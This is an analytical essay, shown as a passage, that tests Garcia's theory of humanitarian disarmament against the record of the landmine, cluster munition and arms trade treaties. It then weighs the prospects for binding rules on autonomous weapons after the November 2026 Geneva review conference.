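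Garcia has some evidence for landmines. She writes, without giving a source, that the convention dissuaded Israel from mining the barrier between it and the Palestinian territories. She also writes that the United States had not deployed mines since the 1991 Gulf War. The ICRC figures she quotes are more useful. They show one reported instance of use by a state in 2009 and 2010, an almost complete end to the legal trade, and 39 states that had stopped producing mines, including five that were not parties to the convention.

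Those five had no legal duty to stop. Stigma may have persuaded them, but the treaty had also removed most of their customers, so a producer with no interest in the norm might have closed its factory anyway. The American example is weaker evidence, because after 1991 the United States fought few campaigns in which a defensive minefield would have been much use.

Garcia's other example is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not in force. Even China condemned North Korea's testing, which she takes as a sign of the norm's reach. But China and the United States both have strong reasons of their own to oppose a nuclear-armed North Korea, so a realist would expect the same condemnation.

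### Three successes and no failures

Garcia's choice of cases limits what this evidence can prove. Her regimes range from established to recent to developing, and all concern how states wage war, but the three she examines in detail all ended in a treaty. Testing whether her conditions produce regimes requires looking at failed campaigns too. If those campaigns also had good evidence, a champion state and the support of the ICRC, then something else explains why the three succeeded.

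Soon after the article appeared, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies advocacy networks, made a related point in *Reversing the Gun Sights Revisited* (Duck of Minerva, 2015). She praised the article's description of the movement but classed the article as theory-building. She said scholars should turn its insights into testable propositions and compare them with advocacy on other issues. She also asked how well a strategy of making new norms changes what states do, and how much campaigners lose by working so closely with governments.

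Carpenter's book *'Lost' Causes* (2014), which Garcia cites, examines how causes become campaigns, a stage that Garcia's model mostly skips. Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations, including the ICRC, vet the causes that reach them, and that many never become campaigns. The choice depends on relations within the network as well as the severity of the harm. One of her cases is the early call to stop robotic weapons, which the leading organisations did not take up at first. This selection makes the missing comparison a more serious problem, since campaigners may have chosen landmines partly because they thought they could win. A method that works on causes selected for their prospects could do much worse on others.

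Garcia lists depleted uranium and incendiary weapons among the emerging regimes and notes that there is less activity on both, but she doesn't pursue the comparison. Campaigners could describe burns and contaminated land in the same humanitarian terms, and existing IHL applied equally. She would have learned more about her conditions by asking why those efforts stalled than by studying another success. The nuclear weapons campaign provides a fairer test, because she described it before anyone knew the result. It produced a ban in 2017, as her model would suggest, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The model seems better at predicting whether a treaty will appear than whether it will change the behaviour of the states that own the weapon.

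### Landmines and cluster munitions since 2015

Garcia wrote that the landmine ban had created a taboo that made it "almost unthinkable" for states to use the weapon. By late 2026 that was clearly not true of all states. The *Landmine Monitor*, the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found new use by five governments (Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran) and by armed groups in twelve countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The war in Ukraine has also brought new ways of laying mines. At a press conference on the previous year's survey, reported by UNIDIR (2025), the researchers described images that Russian soldiers had posted of drones delivering at least four types of anti-personnel mine.

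Four of the five governments never joined the convention, so a defender of the theory could say that the taboo still holds among members. The fifth, Ukraine, did join. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), Ukraine used mines and in July 2025 tried to suspend its obligations. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty. A party at war can withdraw from the convention, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends, which probably explains why Ukraine declared a suspension instead.

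Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland could leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they were at peace. All five had left by 2026, citing the security situation in their region. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lithuania, the only one of the five to have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, also left that treaty in 2025, according to The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*

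Here the threat changed much more than the weapon did, and five exposed states gave up the norm, as a realist would predict. Garcia's claim that making a regime changes what governments count as their interests fits these cases poorly. Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty only in 2012, fifteen years after it opened, and may never have accepted its view of security. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. It led the effort to ban cluster munitions and was an early supporter of the landmine ban, so Garcia's mechanism may work on the governments that build a regime and much less on those that join late.

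The former British defence secretary Ben Wallace has also made the case for leaving. In Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, he says that unless the treaties can be updated for modern security needs, "we must leave them". *Withdrawal symptoms*, a blog post, replies that advocates of withdrawal offer no real evidence that the weapons are needed. It quotes the heads of the Nordic Red Cross societies, who see "no convincing evidence" that the military utility of mines has changed, and argues that drones and precision weapons have made mines more obsolete than ever. If so, the best current defence of the ban is that substitutes are available, which is close to the realist explanation of why states accepted it.

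American conduct also shows how far the norm reaches. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. President Biden had restricted American forces' use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved a transfer of them to Ukraine. Officials said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail to explode and that the mines would become inert when their batteries ran out. Both assurances concern civilians' safety after the fighting, so a government outside the treaties still felt it had to answer the campaigners' objection. This supports Garcia's argument about reputation, although the concern stopped neither transfer and the M85's record gave good reason to doubt the stated failure rate.

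### What the landmine ban has achieved

Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether governments still observe the taboo, because they include victims of other munitions and of mines laid long ago. The *Landmine Monitor* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. MAG reports that the total was 10 per cent higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, account for just over half of it, and neither belongs to the convention. In Syria, casualties rose as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Estimates from the 1990s of more than 20,000 casualties a year suggest a large long-term fall, but those were rough and predate the *Monitor*'s records, which began in 1999.

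The convention's membership has fallen only slightly, from 164 parties at the start of 2025 to 162, because the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined as five states left. The new parties hardly make up for the departures, since unlike the five that left, none of them borders Russia.

The clearest achievements are practical. Parties to the Mine Ban Convention must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and the United Nations counts more than 55 million mines destroyed since the late 1990s and over 30 countries cleared. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025, but that the area cleared or released as safe fell that year. On Garcia's own measure, the effect on people's lives, the Convention has done a great deal of good, and much of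 it will last even if governments change their view of their interests, because the mines they have destroyed can't injure anyone.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty has more than 110 parties, including China, which joined in 2020. Russia and India have not joined. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump told the UN that the country would not become a party. This supports the simpler explanation that America changed its vote earlier because a different president was in office.

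Compliance is harder to judge, because governments assess their own exports. Garcia cites Erickson's research on arms embargoes to illustrate the tension between the positions states adopt to protect their reputations and what they do when material interests are at stake. Britain, which championed the treaty, is an example. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had unlawfully licensed arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen without assessing whether Saudi forces had already broken IHL. The court applied Britain's export criteria, which contain a test similar to the treaty's. Ministers then made the assessment, decided that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. The rules had given campaigners grounds to sue, and the case interrupted new licences for about a year.

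## Whether the conditions hold for autonomous weapons and military AI

### Delegitimizing a function

Landmine campaigners argued that a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at first argued much the same about autonomous weapons. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer say they think this was a mistake. They point out that weapons opposed as indiscriminate become acceptable once people believe they can distinguish civilians from combatants, so better software could end the case for a ban.

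Rosert and Sauer have a broader complaint about the landmine campaign as a model. Autonomy is a function and not a class of object, so the campaign has neither a recognisable device nor a characteristic injury, like the lost limbs of mine victims, to point to. Campaigners stigmatise a weapon by drawing a bright line around it, which is hard to do with something that comes in degrees. (Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to found the campaign, so this is criticism from a supporter.)

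Governments have at least come closer to a definition of autonomous weapons. Many now use a version of the one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which is similar to the campaigners'. But this definition also covers missile defences such as Iron Dome and the American Patriot and Phalanx, so a treaty would have to specify which autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

Rosert and Sauer would argue from human dignity, on the grounds that a machine that decides to kill a person treats that person as an object, however accurate it is. They would also replace the ban on a category of weapons with a duty. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* proposes a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

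Technical progress cannot refute the dignity argument, which is an advantage. But the argument fits Garcia's theory poorly, because the campaigns she describes succeed by drawing attention to what a weapon does to its victims. Sceptical generals can also object that an artillery shell respects its victim's dignity no better. And because the argument applies only to weapons aimed at people, it gives little reason to restrict an autonomous system that attacks radar stations, even though such a system might start a war by mistake.

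The American legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman oppose any general ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Hoover Institution paper, they argue that automation arrives in small steps, none of which looks like crossing a line. They imagine an armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it points out enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A still later one fires by itself and needs permission only when predicted civilian harm exceeds a set level. Enemies can jam the radio link between robot and soldier, which gives armies a reason to do without it.

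They also think a ban would rule out weapons that might spare civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows its benefits. They would prefer codes of conduct developed from existing law, and national weapons reviews that the United States would be more open about.

The war in Ukraine has confirmed Anderson and Waxman's point about jamming, since both sides now fit some drones with software that completes an attack after the drone loses contact with its operator. But Anderson and Waxman also warn that unlawful autonomous weapons are much easier to build than lawful ones, and voluntary codes do least to restrain the governments most willing to build them. The gradual development of autonomous weapons is a better argument against banning a category of weapon than against requiring human control, which a treaty could demand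 at every step.

### Public opinion and evidence of harm

Opinion polls suggest that the stigma already exists. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support was similarly strong in France and Germany, but a question about controlling AI weapons in general is easy to agree with.

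Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, tested how firm such opinions are. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments that presented different groups of Americans with different circumstances. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. A government that wants these weapons will describe those circumstances to the public. Delegitimization among the public may therefore be widespread but weak.

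Recent wars provide limited evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. AI-assisted weapons have been used in several of them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), but "AI-assisted" covers many functions, including navigation. Even activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances and not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

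It is hard to show that a weapon's autonomy caused a particular harm. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described attacks in Libya involving Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person on its own. Fragments of a drone can identify the model, but investigators would need its software logs to tell whether a person or a program selected the target, and the army that launched the drone keeps those logs. Surgeons treating mine injuries and clearance teams counting unexploded bomblets could document the harm without the cooperation of the army that used the weapons.

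Software that proposes targets raises a different problem, because a person approves each attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The magazine's sources also said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli army denied using a system that identifies militants and said that analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, many people died because of the casualty limit, which would have been just as deadly with a list compiled by humans. This makes it hard for campaigners to show how many of the civilians who died would have lived without the software.

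### The campaign and its governments

The second condition, multilevel agency, is much closer to being met than in 2015. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. The ICRC, which was still not asking for a treaty in 2017, changed its position in May 2021 and recommended new binding rules, in three parts:

- a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain
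- a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people
- restrictions on all others, including limits on their targets, on how long and over what area they operate, and on use near civilians, together with human supervision and the ability to switch them off

This design solves much of the problem of definition. It would allow a ship's missile defence within limits and prohibit an autonomous drone that targets infantry. Verification remains difficult. The ICRC (2026) followed up in August with a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain.

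Austria has come closest to being the champion state. It has sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and hosted an international conference on them in Vienna in 2024. In October 2026 it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The seven resemble one of Garcia's core groups, but they include no African or Asian state. The group behind the landmine ban included South Africa and the Philippines.

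### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Campaigners had been working towards the CCW's Seventh Review Conference as a deadline because the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations to start in 2026. An expert group met in September to prepare for the conference. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines and said that IHL already provided a framework. Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. The United States also asked at least six other governments for their backing, and the group adopted a heavily weakened report.

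On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise. States would negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and complete a draft protocol by the end of those talks. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters of binding rules, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline.

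*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which promotes a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news agencies'. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions, in which the protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

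At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions. By half past three the text contained neither, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but the objections he describes in the last hours are Russia's. The better evidence against the United States is its lobbying before September and its late changes to the expert group's text.

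Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The wording is a small advance on earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties told their experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument. The experts are now to produce the instrument itself. Dropping "negotiate" may also matter less than the argument over it suggests, because the General Assembly has used "elaborate" when setting up treaty negotiations, for example on cybercrime. But in that case the Assembly specified a convention. The Geneva text leaves the instrument's legal force undecided, and Russia or the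 United States can veto any attempt to decide it.

### A treaty without the major powers

Norway announced its conference on cluster munitions on the day the CCW's 2006 review conference closed. No government had done the same for autonomous weapons by early December 2026. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas the killer robots campaign had stayed for two review conferences before the one in 2026. The article partly attributes the delay to the pandemic's disruption of diplomacy.

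The 2006 conference ended with a declaration on cluster munitions that only 25 states backed. About four times as many now ask for binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a shortage of supporters doesn't explain the delay. The effort seems to lack a government with money and diplomatic weight that will accept a quarrel with Washington. Norway and Canada accepted one before, but they now rely on the United States against a more threatening Russia. Norway did ask for a strong mandate in October, but within the CCW. The new mandate gives hesitant governments another reason to wait until 2028.

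Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes the case for negotiating outside the CCW. The processes that produced the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapon bans brought together states with a common purpose, set deadlines, allowed votes and let campaigners and survivors take part. The landmine negotiators went furthest in protecting their purpose by giving full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. In the CCW, by contrast, Russia used up two days of a five-day meeting in March 2022 on procedure. The report also argues that a strong treaty would influence even the states that refused to join.

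That last claim is weaker here than it was for landmines. Outsiders can see whether an army lays mines but usually can't see whether a drone chose its own target, so a government that uses autonomous weapons risks less embarrassment. A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and perhaps China would also leave out many of the leading developers, and governments that feel vulnerable might later withdraw, as five European states did from the Mine Ban Convention.

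Rosert and Sauer suggest staying in the CCW and contesting its consensus practice, since the convention doesn't strictly require consensus. That would keep the existing forum, but the states that benefit from the veto would resist, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The Assembly is probably more practical. A treaty outside the CCW would still be worth having for its effect on its members' conduct and for the purchasing and export rules they would need to adopt, but it would do little about a race between America and its rivals.

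### Reputation and military value

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Support had barely changed from the year before, when the Assembly asked only for discussions "with a view to future negotiations".

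Still, the 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The resolution referred to "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding, and three weeks later the campaign could count only 98 states in favor of binding rules. Some 65 governments apparently wanted to be seen supporting the resolution without committing to a treaty. India and Turkey, which had sided with Washington in September, weren't among the five that voted no. Garcia describes this concern for reputation, but here it affected the governments that had the least to give up.

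The opponents showed little embarrassment. Governments denied using cluster munitions in the cases Garcia cites, but they defend autonomous weapons in humanitarian terms. At a CCW meeting in July 2022, Russia claimed that such weapons can't "panic" as people do, and India and the United States joined it in arguing that the weapons can reduce civilian casualties. Campaigners can't use a humanitarian standard to shame a government that says its weapons will meet it better than soldiers do, at least until they have evidence that the weapons don't.

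Concern for their reputations may explain why Russia and the United States accepted some mandate instead of blocking all of them. But they gave up almost nothing by accepting it, since they kept their veto. Both expect autonomy to help them react faster than an enemy and keep fighting through jamming. Armies that examined anti-personnel mines in the 1990s often concluded that they could do without them. Few armies have concluded the same about autonomy, and every advance in AI makes that conclusion less likely.

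### Which treaty is the nearest model

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is the nearest model for autonomous weapons. The Mine Ban Convention fits less well because it covers a device that soldiers can recognise and destroy, and it does not need to distinguish acceptable versions from unacceptable ones. The cluster munition negotiators faced governments that owned the weapon, valued it and disagreed about how to define it. They started from a general prohibition and made governments argue for each exception. Negotiators could do the same with the ICRC's proposals by prohibiting autonomous attacks on people and making armies justify any other use of autonomous weapons.

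The comparison is awkward in one respect, since the cluster munitions ban exempts some weapons partly because each submunition can detect and engage a single target. In 2008, humanitarian negotiators thus treated a limited kind of autonomy as a safeguard for civilians, much as Anderson and Waxman would.

The Arms Trade Treaty seems a better model for military AI as a whole, because it regulates what governments do with weapons that remain legal. Similar rules could require governments to test targeting software, record its recommendations and give officers enough time to reject them. A ban would have to define the forbidden software, and armies could change their software before diplomats updated the definition.

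But the Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports, which outsiders can sometimes observe because they need a licence and a buyer. That is how campaigners could challenge British sales to Saudi Arabia in court. An officer uses targeting software inside a headquarters, usually in secret. So rules on conduct would suit the technology better than a ban, but would be harder to enforce than the treaty, which is already weak. They would work best if they created records that a court or an investigator could later demand.

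The treaty is also a useful procedural precedent because its sponsors took a blocked text to the General Assembly. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the CCW's experts produce a good text and Russia rejects it. This would be harder than it was in 2013 because the United States, which voted with the sponsors then, now opposes binding rules.

Non-binding declarations avoid these fights and can cover more uses of AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 governments endorsed, though not Russia or China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty campaign has obtained anything comparable from those two governments. But such promises have no procedure for checking compliance, and a new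 president can drop them without having to withdraw from a treaty. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of voluntary principles. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, both declined, even though the principles had no legal force.
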